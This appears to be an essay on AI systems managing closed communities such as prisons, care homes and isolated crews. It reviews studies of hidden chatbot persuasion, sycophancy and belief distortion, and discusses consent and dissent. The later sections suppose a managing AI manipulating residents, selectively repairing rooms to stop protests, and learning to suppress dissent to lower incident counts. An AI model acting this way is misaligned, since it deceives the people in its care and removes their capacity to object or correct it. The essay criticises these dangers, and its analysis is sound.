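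Lack of opportunity can't be the whole explanation, though. Velez and colleagues estimate that even people who encountered the argument moved by only about 0.09 points. Users whose earlier conversations offered more openings later had over twice as many persuasive conversations, but changed their minds no more than the others. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences mentioning basic income totaled a median of 54 words in hidden attempts, compared with 212 in open ones.

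Users were slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it. But they trusted it as much as the control group did and sent about as many messages.

A side experiment on the same site shows that the setting matters. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which took a favourable view of social media with some of them. Discussing this one assigned topic moved opinions about five times as far as the eight-week campaign did, and 60 percent of the shift remained three weeks later. A managing AI can also assign topics, for example by requiring residents to complete a weekly review.

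### Flattery and familiarity

Several weeks with an AI may change how people feel about it and about each other more than it changes their politics. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship advice with an AI on five consecutive days. Some versions had information from earlier conversations or a questionnaire, and one had no information about its users. People's sense of the AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on repeated contact than on whether it had this information, and an AI managing a community would have repeated contact with everyone in it.

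Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, studied AI that flatters users by agreeing with them. Over three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had 12 conversations about personal problems with an agreeable, neutral or challenging AI, or had none. By the end, people who had used the agreeable AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who had used the neutral AI.

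This is a small difference, and the agreeable AI did not lead people to spend less time with others. But the study used OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, which kept no memory between conversations and had not been instructed to come between people. The result is a weak version of the earlier example in which an AI gradually draws a resident away from her friends. Even a small loss of satisfaction might matter more in a winter crew of twelve, where companionship is already limited, than in a city.

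Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, cite this study to argue that safety tests miss harm that builds up over many replies that are each acceptable. They do not claim that repeated use must be harmful. They also cite a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the type of chatbot conversation made no significant difference to people's wellbeing. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling.

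### What happens in ordinary conversations

These studies relied on paid volunteers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) instead examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week in December 2025. AI models rated the conversations so that the researchers didn't have to read private messages.

The researchers call a person disempowered if their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't really their own, or their actions don't fit their values. By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if they understand their situation and act on what matters to them. The researchers could rarely tell someone's true values from a transcript, so they mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could have one of these effects. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a delusion,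 or someone might hand over decisions in many areas of their life.

The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and the other two were rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but under 1 percent of those about software. At the overall rate, 1,000 prisoners who each had ten conversations a day would together have seven or eight conversations a day with a severe risk of distorted beliefs. The number might be higher, since prisoners would presumably ask more about their families than about software.

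The AI seldom invented falsehoods in these conversations. More often, people asked it to confirm what they already suspected, and it did so emphatically. It sometimes assured users that spies or relatives were persecuting them. A suspicious crew member in the sixth month of an Antarctic winter could easily start a conversation like this.

Sharma and colleagues also looked at more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over that year and rose sharply around June 2025. New Claude models came out around then, but the researchers can't say what caused the rise. Users may have become more willing to confide in the AI, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

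Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, even when they appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. Ratings fell below average when people had acted against their own values, probably because many of them said in the conversation that they regretted it. An operator who judged a managing AI by residents' ratings would therefore learn about some of the harm, but would miss cases where residents didn't know the AI had misled them.

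### Would the effects be stronger in a closed community?

A managing AI would tell residents when to eat and where to work, and could add an argument to any of these messages, whereas the chatbot in the eight-week experiment had to wait for a chance to persuade. Velez and colleagues expect hidden persuasion to hurt commercial chatbots because users may leave, but a prison department would not lose customers by using it.

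Residents may also be unable to check what the AI tells them, possibly for years. Most people can look up a chatbot's claims elsewhere. In their policy experiments, Akbulut and colleagues prevented this for a few minutes by forbidding participants to leave the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the charities were invented. The experiments had no comparison group with free access to the internet, so we can't tell how much this restriction helped the AI.

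A physical robot might have even more influence. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes healthcare research in which people trusted robots more than tablets and were more likely to follow the robots' instructions. But it also cites studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and its equivalent on a screen or smart speaker.

Residents, however, would have first-hand knowledge of much that the AI might want to persuade them about, such as whether their rooms are warm. Changing their minds about such things would be much harder than changing Americans' minds about universal basic income, which the researchers chose partly because few Americans have firm opinions about it. Residents would also have months to learn the AI's habits, and could compare what it told each of them. Users in the eight-week experiment became a little suspicious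 after only a few mentions, and a resident who hears the same reassurance every time the food runs short will probably become more suspicious than they did.

Familiarity may not breed distrust, though. In one of the longer robot studies that Andriella and colleagues cite, participants tended to trust the robot more in later sessions. A lot probably depends on whether people trust the system at first. The prisoners Sykes studied felt no duty to obey their guards and would be unlikely to trust the guards' software. A care-home resident with few people to talk to might come to rely on an AI system.

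A managing AI would probably be most persuasive about things residents can't see, such as why a transfer has been delayed or what officials outside have decided. It would be least persuasive about their daily conditions. If it lied about those conditions and residents stopped believing it, they might also ignore a true warning about smoke or contaminated water.

An AI can also change what people do without changing their minds. The prisoners Crewe studied distrusted the files that officers kept on them, but still behaved as if every line would count. None of these AI experiments gave the AI control over anything participants needed, beyond a few dollars at most. Researchers couldn't ethically let an AI withhold parole as an experiment, but they could test something milder with volunteer crews. For example, the AI could argue for an unpopular change to the work schedule, and the researchers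 could compare crews in which it also controlled the schedule with crews in which it didn't.

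## Can residents consent to being managed by an AI?

Consent can make an otherwise wrong act acceptable, as when the owner's permission makes taking a bicycle borrowing rather than theft. If residents had freely agreed to be managed by an AI, many objections to its control over them would lose their force. An operator will therefore want to show that they agreed, but a signed form may not be enough.

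### The conditions of valid consent

Doctors and researchers usually consider consent valid if the person has the relevant information, has the mental capacity to use it, chooses voluntarily, and is free to withdraw if the arrangement continues over time. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) adds that whoever asks for consent must not mislead the person or hold them in subjection. A prison can hardly meet the second condition when it asks its own prisoners for consent.

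A properly informed resident would know what the AI controls, what it records, what its objective is and who can change that objective. An operator may leave out even basic facts, as one employer did when it didn't tell job applicants that their manager was an AI. The operator may also not know enough to inform residents. When Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on users' ratings, the chatbots learned to target vulnerable users, and a consent form written before the training could not have described this behavior.

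Websites seek consent through what privacy lawyers call notice and choice, disclosing what they do with people's data and asking them to accept. Singh traces this practice to the privacy scholar Alan Westin's work in 1967 and considers it a poor form of consent, because people accept whatever terms they see. The terms are complicated, and nobody can negotiate them.

Capacity to consent is most obviously a problem for people with dementia, but healthy people's judgment also varies. A crew member who has slept badly for months may not be fit to decide whether the AI should also take over the medicine cabinet.

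Whether a choice is voluntary depends largely on what happens to people who refuse. If a prison offers a man a place on an AI-run wing with daily showers, and the other wings allow two a week, he may be sensible to accept. But the prison gets his agreement partly by keeping the alternative bad.

A right to withdraw is useful only if residents have an alternative to the AI. If a care home dismisses the staff who planned meals and medication, a resident who wants to stop using the AI has nobody else to plan them for her.

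### Securus and the recorded calls

In 2023 Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to American prisons and jails, began building AI tools from its archive of recorded calls. It trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons. By late 2025 it had spent about a year piloting a broader model at sites it refuses to name, according to Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*. The software can also analyse video calls, texts and emails. It flags suspicious calls and messages, and human agents decide whether to act. Kevin Elder, the company's president, told MIT Technology Review that the aim was to detect crimes while people were still contemplating them.

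People on both ends of a call hear a notice that Securus is recording it, but they probably didn't know the company might train an AI on what they said. Some could hardly have known, because the seven years of Texas calls must include some made before 2023, when the company began building the tools.

Bianca Tylek, who runs the prisoners' rights group Worth Rises, calls the arrangement "coercive consent". Wilkins quotes her reason in *Prisoners Alarmed to Discover That a Startup Is Training an AI*: "There's literally no other way you can communicate with your family." A detailed explanation of the training before every call would not answer this objection, because a prisoner who wanted to talk to his daughter would still have to accept the training, and so would his daughter, who isn't in prison.

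Tylek also objects that Securus charges prisoners for the calls from which it collects their data. In October 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American telephone companies, voted to raise the price caps it had set the year before. In state prisons the cap would rise from 6 to 11 cents a minute. The new policy also allows companies to pass the costs of recording and monitoring calls on to prisoners.

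Securus replies that its monitoring has helped stop human trafficking, smuggling and gang activity. Scripps News' *AI is now screening prison communications to forecast crimes* notes that the company gave no specific examples of what AI contributed. Good examples would be evidence that the monitoring is useful, but not that anyone agreed to it.

A better argument for the company is that a prison doesn't need consent to monitor calls. Prisons search cells without asking, and few people think they should have to ask. This seems right when the purpose is to keep the prison safe. But then the monitoring rests on the prison's authority, and nobody should say the prisoners agreed to it. Authority to keep a prison safe is also a weak basis for training a product that the company can sell elsewhere.

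Monitoring can also expand to new purposes. The Marshall Project (2025) reports that at least three states used Verus, a competing tool, to search calls for mentions of coronavirus, apparently to track outbreaks. Techdirt's *AI Surveillance Of Prison Calls Scooping Up Millions Of Conversations* describes systems that flag complaints about prison conditions. It also reports that monitoring in Suffolk County took in 2.5 million calls in a year and produced 96 actionable reports, or about one for every 26,000 calls. A few of those reports might have saved lives, but a prisoner who had agreed to monitoring for crime prevention would not have agreed to its use for tracking outbreaks or flagging complaints.

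Such systems are also becoming harder to avoid. The Marshall Project found that many of the large prison telephone companies now include AI monitoring by default, and WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026) reported plans to use it at the Orleans Parish jail. Stan points out that the maker of Verus advertises that its newer voice product identifies people "even when they don't want to be identified".

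### What research ethics learned from prisons

Researchers faced the same problem decades ago. From the 1950s until 1974, doctors working under Albert Kligman at Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia tested shampoos, foot powders, dioxin, radioactive isotopes and mind-altering drugs on prisoners. Kligman recalled seeing "acres of skin" on his first visit, according to Reiter (2009). Robinson, in an article for the research-ethics organisation PRIM&R, writes that the men learned very little about the risks and that many were left with lasting illnesses. They earned $2 to $3 a day, according to *Past abuses tar studies with prison populations* (2003).

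After journalists exposed abuses of this kind, Congress set up a commission on research ethics, whose members visited prisons and talked to the men. The Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Considerations for Research Involving Prisoners* (2007) recounts that a prisoner at Jackson State Prison in Michigan told them the research unit was the only place in the prison where people didn't die, and asked, "Just what is it that you think you are protecting us from?"

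In *Research Involving Prisoners* (1976), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects reported that nearly all the participating prisoners said they had volunteered freely and wanted the research to continue. It still concluded that prisons were not open enough, and prisoners' choices not voluntary enough, for such research. The commissioners recognised that respecting people normally means letting them act on their own choices, but argued that when people regularly do things they would avoid if they were better off, respect means protecting them from whatever pushes them into it.

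This reasoning could justify overruling almost any poor person's choice of job. The Commission partly avoided that by asking for better conditions. It would allow research that did not benefit the participants if there was a compelling reason to use prisoners and the prison met a long list of standards. These included working toilets, uncensored contact with people outside, other work with pay comparable to the research, and a grievance committee that included elected prisoners. On this view, prisoners could give better consent if life was decent for those who refused. The Institute of Medicine notes that the detailed living standards never became part of the regulations.

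The regulations, 45 CFR 46, Subpart C, date from 1978, and eCFR's *Permitted research involving prisoners* shows them still in force in 2026. The text published by the US health department (HHS) requires an ethics board to approve each study. The board must include a prisoner or a prisoners' representative, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison. The board must also check that the benefits of taking part, compared with ordinary prison life, are not so large that they impair prisoners' ability to weigh the risks in a "limited choice environment". The risks must be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept, and parole boards must not take participation into account.

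Most plans for a managing AI in a prison would probably fail the parole condition. An AI that managed prisoners' daily lives would record how they behaved, and officials would want to use those records when deciding whom to release. The review board would also have to ask whether free people would accept the same risks. The Commission's advice to be especially careful with research meant to make prisoners conform would apply as well. But the rules cover only research that HHS conducts or funds, so a company that trains a model at its own expense, or a prison that buys one, doesn't have to follow them.

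The protection has also done harm. In 1997 New York State had an estimated 9,456 prisoners with HIV, but only eight were enrolled in clinical trials, which could then offer access to new drugs. In 2006 the Institute of Medicine advised the government to allow riskier studies if they might benefit the prisoners themselves, according to Prison Legal News' *Panel suggests using prisoners in drug trials*. A complete ban on AI management could do similar harm. A prisoner whom officers bully might well prefer to be managed by software because it doesn't hold grudges.

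### Leaving an isolation study

American researchers also have to tell volunteers that they can stop at any time without penalty. In an isolation study this right can be hard to use, even when volunteers are physically free to leave.

*When a Mars Simulation Goes Wrong* describes a crew of four who moved into a dome on a Hawaiian volcano in February 2018 for an eight-month mission called HI-SEAS. On the fifth morning the power failed, and one of them got an electric shock while switching to the backup generator. The doctor on call didn't answer. When the ambulance arrived, Lisa Stojanovski, a crew member, headed for the door. The commander stopped her, warning that going out would break the simulation, and she stayed inside even though she was angry.

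Stojanovski withdrew after the crew had left the dome and the lead researcher couldn't promise to fix the safety problems on her list before an investigation. The staff were understanding. Her crewmates tried to talk her out of it, because the rules didn't allow a crew of three, so her departure would end the mission for everyone. A staff member later told the reporter that her leaving surprised nobody, since she had been more timid than the others in training. She disputed this, saying she had been the first to volunteer to go outside that morning.

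She used her right to leave, but three other people bore the consequences. The organisers could have reduced the pressure by starting with the usual six people. One organiser had argued for delaying the mission until they found more people, but the others overruled him.

Pay can also make leaving harder. The Mars-500 volunteers were to receive about $100,000 each, according to *Moscow 'Mars mission' ends after 520 days* (2011). This pressure is less worrying for a free person with other ways to earn a living than for a prisoner. The Commission considered a compromise in which sponsors would pay the same rate as outside prison, but prisoners would receive only the prison rate. The rest would go into a fund for all the prisoners or be held until the participant's release.

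### When someone else consents

Many care home residents have dementia, and relatives or staff often agree to monitoring for them. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires capacity to be judged separately for each decision. A woman who can't manage her savings may still be able to understand and weigh up whether she wants a camera in her bedroom, in which case the decision is hers. If she can't, her daughter has no automatic right to decide for her. Unless the daughter has legal authority, for example through a power of attorney, staff normally have to act in the woman's best interests and consult the family.

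People who consent on a resident's behalf have interests of their own. A daughter may want reassurance at night, and a manager may want to employ fewer night staff. Both could sincerely believe the sensors are for the resident's good. The Commission did not accept administrative convenience as a sufficient reason to choose prisoners for research, and it should not be enough here either.

Philosophers disagree about what a substitute decision-maker should aim for. Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes people expressed while competent should govern their later care, even if they now seem content with something else. Rebecca Dresser replied that this neglects the person who is living with dementia now. Suppose a resident agreed to an AI companion when he was well, but its voice now frightens him. Dworkin's view favours leaving it on, at least if the agreement reflected something the resident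 cared about deeply. Dresser's view is more convincing in this case, because the fear returns every day and turning the companion off would end it. A person who can no longer give valid consent can still object, for example by pulling off a sensor.

A managing AI also creates a new difficulty for substitutes. The daughter would probably rely partly on the AI's reports to judge whether her mother was happy, and those reports might be selective. If the AI's reward depended on the family's satisfaction, it would have an incentive to influence the daughter as well as the mother.

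### Can a crew bind itself for two years?

A crew on its way to Mars can't go home, so it has to give up the freedom to leave in advance. Whether it should also give up the freedom to dismiss its manager is a separate question, because the journey doesn't require an AI to have authority over work shifts and private messages.

Some advance commitment is reasonable, since a crew needs to know that its only engineer won't resign in month nine. People also bind themselves against moods they expect to have later. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. He could reasonably do this because he knew what the danger was and when it would be over, and the sailors gained nothing by keeping him tied up. But a crew signing up for two years under an AI wouldn't know what the system would be like after several updates. If the AI also judged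 which of the crew's later objections were just moods, it would be deciding when to release them from their commitment.

An advance agreement should therefore cover specific powers for a fixed time, and lapse if the operator changes the system's goals. Otherwise the crew could end up like the second crew of Biosphere 2, whose managers were replaced soon after the crew agreed to live under them.

One crew member might also change her mind when the other five haven't. She could stop talking to the AI and keep her own timetable, but the six of them can't each have a different oxygen policy. The crew is therefore choosing a government, and political philosophers have long doubted that consent can justify one. John Locke thought that people consent tacitly to a government by living in its territory. David Hume answered that we might as well say a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on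 a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left. This almost literally describes a spacecraft. Hanna Pitkin, whose argument Singh summarises, concluded that we should ask whether a government deserves obedience. A crew could ask the same of an AI by looking at what it does and whether anyone can correct it.

### Consent renewed under the AI's influence

If residents were asked again every few months, they would know the system and could refuse, but the AI would also have had months to influence them. The resident in the earlier example, whom an AI gradually drew away from her friends outside, would gladly renew her consent, since she now rates her life 8 out of 10.

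Renewal is evidence of good treatment only if badly treated people would be more likely to refuse. Suppose we initially think an AI is equally likely to treat its crew well or badly. If 95 percent of well-treated crews would renew and only 20 percent of badly treated ones would, a renewal raises the probability of good treatment to 83 percent. If the AI is so good at keeping people content that 90 percent of badly treated crews would also renew, the probability rises only to 51 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a high renewal rate could be almost worthless as evidence.

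Influence alone can't be enough to invalidate consent. Every school, army and monastery shapes the people who later say they are glad they joined, and nobody rejects all of their testimony. It matters whether the influence worked by giving people reasons, and whether they could check those reasons with someone who had no stake in the answer. A monk can usually talk to former monks, but a resident whose only source of information is the managing AI has no comparable way to check.

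It would help to ask people for their consent after they had spent some time away. Stojanovski said that her view of the mission changed once she was off the mountain, though this is only one case, and having just seen how the organisers responded to an accident may also have influenced her. A care home could arrange for residents to stay with relatives before asking them to renew their consent, and a polar programme could ask its crew after the winter. A crew halfway to Mars could not take time away before deciding.

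### Dynamic consent and data trusts

*Engineering the Future of R&D* (Zhavoronkov and Leung, 2025) is the most detailed recent attempt to build continuing consent into a residential community. It proposes a biotechnology hub where researchers would live, work, shop and receive medical care under a central AI operating system with a single operator. Their homes would collect health data continuously, and an iris scan at the door could also check the blood vessels in the eye. The shops and leisure facilities would be aimed at "reducing the need to leave the facility", so that the data had fewer gaps.

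Zhavoronkov works for an AI drug-discovery company and Leung for investment firms, industries that such hubs might benefit. They acknowledge that a single authority raises serious concerns, and they reject one-off consent because nobody can foresee how researchers will use the data. They instead propose dynamic consent, in which residents use a digital interface to approve or refuse each use and can change their minds at any time. They also suggest a data trust, in which residents pool their rights over their data and an independent trustee has a legal duty to manage those rights in the residents' interest.

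Dynamic consent would improve on the Securus notice. A prisoner could allow staff to monitor his calls for safety but refuse to let a company train AI on them. But dynamic consent covers only the use of data, and a managing AI does much more. A resident could refuse a study of her sleep and still have no say in the rules for her building. In the hub, an AI agent on her own device would manage her permissions and recommend ways to improve her health. If the operator supplied that agent, the party that wanted her data would be helping her decide whether to give it. She might also get tired of the requests and leave everything on the default setting.

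The residents are also the research staff, so one who refuses might fall out with the operator and lose her job, her home and her doctor at the same time.

A data trust deals with this better because the trustee bargains for all residents. The operator can easily tolerate one resident's refusal, but not a trustee withholding the whole community's data. Much would depend on who appointed the trustee and whether residents could dismiss them. Zhavoronkov and Leung also propose an oversight board that includes elected residents, but they don't give it any specific power to overrule the operator.

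### The case for letting people choose

People can still choose a strict life. In late 2026 four volunteers left a simulated Mars base in Houston after 378 days without windows or live calls to their families (Loggins, *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars*, 2026). Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, called it "living in captivity of our own free will" (The Straits Times, *Crew from NASA's simulated Mars mission emerges after 378 days in isolation*, 2026). It would be insulting to tell her that she hadn't chosen it freely.

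Joining an army is a greater commitment than agreeing to be managed by an AI, since a soldier who walks out can go to prison, yet most people accept that an adult can enlist. Some residents would also have good reasons to choose an AI manager. An old man might prefer a sensor in his room to a stranger who opens the door every two hours at night, and it would be paternalistic to refuse him that because the same system might harm other residents.

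The people in these examples could have chosen other lives when they joined, but prisoners and many refugees can't. Religious orders have even willing recruits commit in stages. Under the Catholic Church's law, a novice spends at least a year in the community, then at least three more under temporary vows, before making a commitment for life. A space agency could copy this by having a crew live under the AI for a month near home, and then for a season somewhere they could leave, before asking them to commit to two years. A prison could offer a comparable choice only if it kept a wing run by people, with the same food, visits and chance of parole, for prisoners who refused.

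## What happens to dissent?

People who dislike how an organisation treats them can leave it or complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Residents of a closed community can't easily leave, so they mostly have to speak up if they want something to change. Political scientists disagree about whether being unable to leave makes people's complaints stronger or easier to ignore.

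### Leaving or complaining

Hirschman thought exit (leaving) and voice (complaining) worked like a hydraulic system, in which pressure that escapes through one is no longer available to the other. When parents move their children from a failing state school to a private one, the school loses the people most likely to complain, and its officials may welcome that. The same could happen in a care home. Families with money and time would move a neglected parent elsewhere, leaving behind the residents whose relatives seldom visit.

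On this view, preventing people from leaving should make them speak up more. William Roberts Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder reached the opposite conclusion in 2017 using a formal model. Schoppa's *Taking Voice Seriously* (2022) describes and disputes it. In their model, a government takes something from a citizen, who can leave, protest or put up with it. The government gives it back only if it needs the citizen to stay and the citizen would be better off leaving than accepting the loss. Their example is the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40 percent of the Swedish stock market and could take its capital abroad, so governments kept taxes on capital low without being asked. In the model, people who can't leave keep quiet because they have nothing to threaten the government with, and protesting would be wasted effort.

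Schoppa objects that the model leaves out how people come to act together. It also assumes that the government already knows everything it needs to know, and that one side's gain is always the other's loss. People who can't escape a problem on their own have more reason to join forces, as they would if a dictator raised the price of water fivefold. People who stay in one place for years also form friendships that make organising easier. And a ruler learns from the first signs of unrest that he has gone too far, so he may retreat long before anyone could overthrow him. Schoppa therefore expects rulers to respond when people can leave very easily and when they can't leave at all, and to neglect them most in between. He bases this prediction on theory, without data, and calls for experiments.

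Evidence from prisons gives him some support. In July 2013 about 30,000 California prisoners refused meals to protest against indefinite solitary confinement, in one of the largest prison protests in American history. The organisers were the men with the least chance of leaving. They were four prisoners from rival racial groups in the isolation unit at Pelican Bay, where the state had put prisoners it considered influential close enough together to talk. A settlement in 2015 sharply restricted indefinite solitary confinement, but it ended a lawsuit, so the strike was not the only cause.

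A managing AI would weaken Schoppa's argument, because much of the power he attributes to voice depends on the ruler's ignorance. He cites research by Ahmed and Stasavage, who found that rulers of agricultural societies were more likely to set up councils where the soil varied so much that they couldn't tell how much tax peasants could bear, so a ruler with sensors in every room has less need of a council. An AI might use its knowledge well and fix the heating before anyone complained. It could also work out how cold the rooms can get before residents start to organise, and keep the rooms just above that temperature.

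### Opinions people keep to themselves

Quiet residents may still be unhappy. Kuran (1989) argues in *Sparks and prairie fires* that people who come to dislike their government tend to hide it while the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. This makes the opposition look weaker than it is, giving people a further reason to hide their views. A government that seems secure can then collapse after a minor event makes the opposition look slightly larger.

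Researchers can measure some of this with a list experiment. They give half the respondents a list of harmless statements and the other half the same list plus a sensitive one, and ask only how many statements each person agrees with. The difference between the two averages gives the share who agree with the sensitive statement, without exposing anyone's answer. Carter, Carter and Schick, in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, found that support for the Chinese Communist Party exceeded 90 percent when they asked directly, but was between 50 and 70 percent in list experiments. The gap was smaller in Russia, where Timothy Frye and colleagues found 87 percent support for Vladimir Putin when they asked directly and about 80 percent with lists.

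In Kuran's account, the rulers are often as surprised as everyone else when the change comes. A managing AI that read residents' messages might not be surprised. It could detect that 60 of 100 residents wanted the night curfew lifted while each of the 60 believed they were almost alone. It could then tell each of them, truthfully, that nobody else had complained.

Residents who knew the AI was listening could hide their opinions from it, as the prisoners Crewe studied invented versions of themselves for their assessors. But if the AI carries all the messages and hears most of the conversations, residents who hide their opinions from it will usually hide them from one another too.

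### One person's threshold

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) offers an explanation of how a minor event can set off a large protest. It gives each person a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person does. Joining becomes safer as the crowd grows, and at the threshold it starts to seem worth the risk.

Suppose 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be protesting before that person will join. One person has a threshold of 0 and will act alone, another has a threshold of 1, another has a threshold of 2, and so on up to 99. The first person starts to protest, the second joins her, then the third, and eventually all 100 are protesting. If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the first person still protests, but nobody joins her. The average threshold has risen only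 from 49.5 to 49.51.

Let r(t) be the percentage of people who have joined after step t, and F(x) the percentage whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the protest stops growing when F(r) = r. After one step, 1 percent of each crowd has joined. The protest keeps growing in the first crowd, where 2 percent have a threshold of 1 or lower, but stops in the second, where only 1 percent do.

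Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe a crowd that riots as radicals, and a crowd in which only one person does as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, even though the two crowds are almost identical. Someone managing a closed community could make the same mistake. A wing where one man refuses his dinner may be one person away from a general hunger strike.

Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) replaces the fixed rule with a probability of joining, 1/(1 + e^(m(T − L))). T is a person's threshold and L is the share who have already joined, both as percentages, and a higher m makes people stick more closely to their thresholds. With m set at 0.2, someone in a crowd of 100 who wants two companions has a 45 percent chance of joining when there is only one. A protest can therefore keep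 growing even when the number who have joined falls slightly short of the next person's threshold.

In their simulated groups of 100, where thresholds varied from person to person and averaged 25, only a quarter of protests spread to nearly everyone when people followed the fixed rule. With the added randomness, all the protests spread that far within about 25 steps. Groups of ten remained much harder to predict. In a group that small, one missing person leaves a gap of ten percentage points, and the chance that someone joins despite that gap is only 12 percent. So a single person's decision probably matters much more in a winter crew of twelve than in a prison of a thousand. These results come from simulations, though, and Granovetter didn't test his model on real crowds either.

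### Stopping a protest before it starts

An AI that knew each resident well could use thresholds to prevent or limit protests. Suppose the heating fails in a building whose 100 residents have the thresholds of Granovetter's first crowd. If the AI repairs only the radiator of the one person who would protest alone, nobody protests. If it instead repairs only the radiator of the person with a threshold of 10, the protest stops at ten people. Moving either person to another building would have the same effect, and in every case the other 99 rooms would stay cold.

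Nobody would have much to object to. The resident with the warm room is satisfied, and her file records a fault that she reported and the AI fixed. A transfer might come with a better job. There was no protest for the other 99 to see fail, and as far as each of them can tell, nobody minded the cold very much.

An appeals board wouldn't help either, since it could review every decision and find each one reasonable, or even generous. Amrute argues in *Can an algorithmic system produce dissent?* that audits and similar checks let people object to a particular decision or refuse a particular system, but seldom examine how algorithmic systems affect people's capacity to dissent. In the cold building, the AI has taken away that capacity without making any decision that people would want to appeal.

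An AI could learn to discourage dissent even if the operator never ordered it to and it has no concept of a protest. If its reward depends on a low number of incidents, it may learn that small favours to certain residents tend to be followed by weeks with fewer incidents.

There is some evidence that governments behave this way when they know more about individuals. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu compared Chinese counties before and after they acquired digital surveillance systems. Local governments with the systems spent more on public security and arrested more political activists, but provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler has to keep everyone fairly content unless he can identify his opponents, in which case he needs to deal only with those few people. The residents with cold rooms would be like the people who received fewer public goods.

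The method has weaknesses. An AI would have to guess people's thresholds from things like who complained first last time. A single event, such as a death in the building, might lower everyone's threshold overnight. In a large community, the AI would also have to keep intervening, because somebody else could always start a protest on impulse. If residents noticed that troublemakers got warm rooms, more of them would have reason to make trouble. The guards Sykes studied also used favours to keep prisoners quiet, but prisoners could see who received them.

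Punishing people after they dissent is much easier to detect, because it tends to leave records like the ones auditors found at Marion after the work stoppage.

### Red codes in Zhengzhou

In June 2022, officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used digital health codes to stop a protest before it began. Several rural banks in Henan province had frozen their customers' deposits in April, and depositors from around the country planned to travel to Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to demand their money. Many then found that their health codes had turned red.

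The health code was part of China's Covid-19 controls. People scanned a QR code with their phones at stations, shops and offices, and an app showed green, yellow or red. A red code was supposed to mean that the person might be infected. It kept them off public transport and out of most buildings, and could send them into quarantine. Some depositors said that relatives who had travelled with them but had no money in the banks had kept their green codes.

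The city's disciplinary commission reported on June 22 that 1,317 depositors had received red codes. Of these, 446 had scanned barcodes after coming to Zhengzhou. The other 871 were outside the city and had scanned pictures of Zhengzhou barcodes that other people sent them, so no health rule could explain their red codes.

No AI was involved in the decision. According to the commission, two officials in the city's Covid headquarters, Feng Xianbin and Zhang Linlin, ordered the red codes without authority, and three other people carried out the order. Feng lost his posts, the city demoted Zhang, and the other three received formal demerits. These are light penalties for trapping more than a thousand people with a false health warning. The commission treated the matter as misconduct by five individuals, but the system was also at fault for letting two officials do this.

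The red codes delayed the protest but didn't end it. They caused outrage across China, including among people with no stake in the banks, because anyone with a phone could imagine getting one. On July 10 hundreds of depositors gathered outside the central bank's Zhengzhou branch, where men in plain clothes beat some of them and dragged them away. The next day the authorities announced that they would start repaying customers with deposits of up to 50,000 yuan.

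The officials failed to hide what they were doing because a red code was visible, obviously false and the same for everyone on the list. A managing AI that scheduled every journey could have given each of the 1,317 people a different problem, such as a full train, a moved appointment or a partial repayment. They might never have realised that they had anything in common.

### Foxconn's closed loop

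A few months later, workers at Foxconn's iPhone factory on the edge of the same city did protest, and their employer gave way on some points. About 200,000 people worked there. When Covid broke out there in October 2022, Foxconn ran the plant as a "closed loop", in which workers lived and worked on site and had no contact with the outside. Workers complained about the food and the risk of infection in the dormitories. At the end of the month many climbed the fences and walked home, some across fields and along motorways.

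Foxconn raised bonuses and recruited replacements with the help of local governments. On the night of November 22 the new recruits began protesting. They said the company had changed the pay terms it had promised, and that they had to share dormitories with infected colleagues. Crowds broke cameras and windows and fought with police and guards in protective suits. Foxconn apologised and blamed the pay dispute on a computer system error. It offered 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) to recruits who would resign and leave, and many thousands accepted.

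In Hirschman's terms, the offer makes sense because Foxconn quieted an angry crowd that couldn't easily leave by paying people to go. But exit doesn't always weaken voice. Hirschman's essay *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic* (1993) describes how mass flight from East Germany and growing demonstrations together brought down the communist government. Something similar may have happened in Zhengzhou. The October walkout left Foxconn desperate for workers just before its busiest season, so the November recruits had more bargaining power than people locked in a factory usually have.

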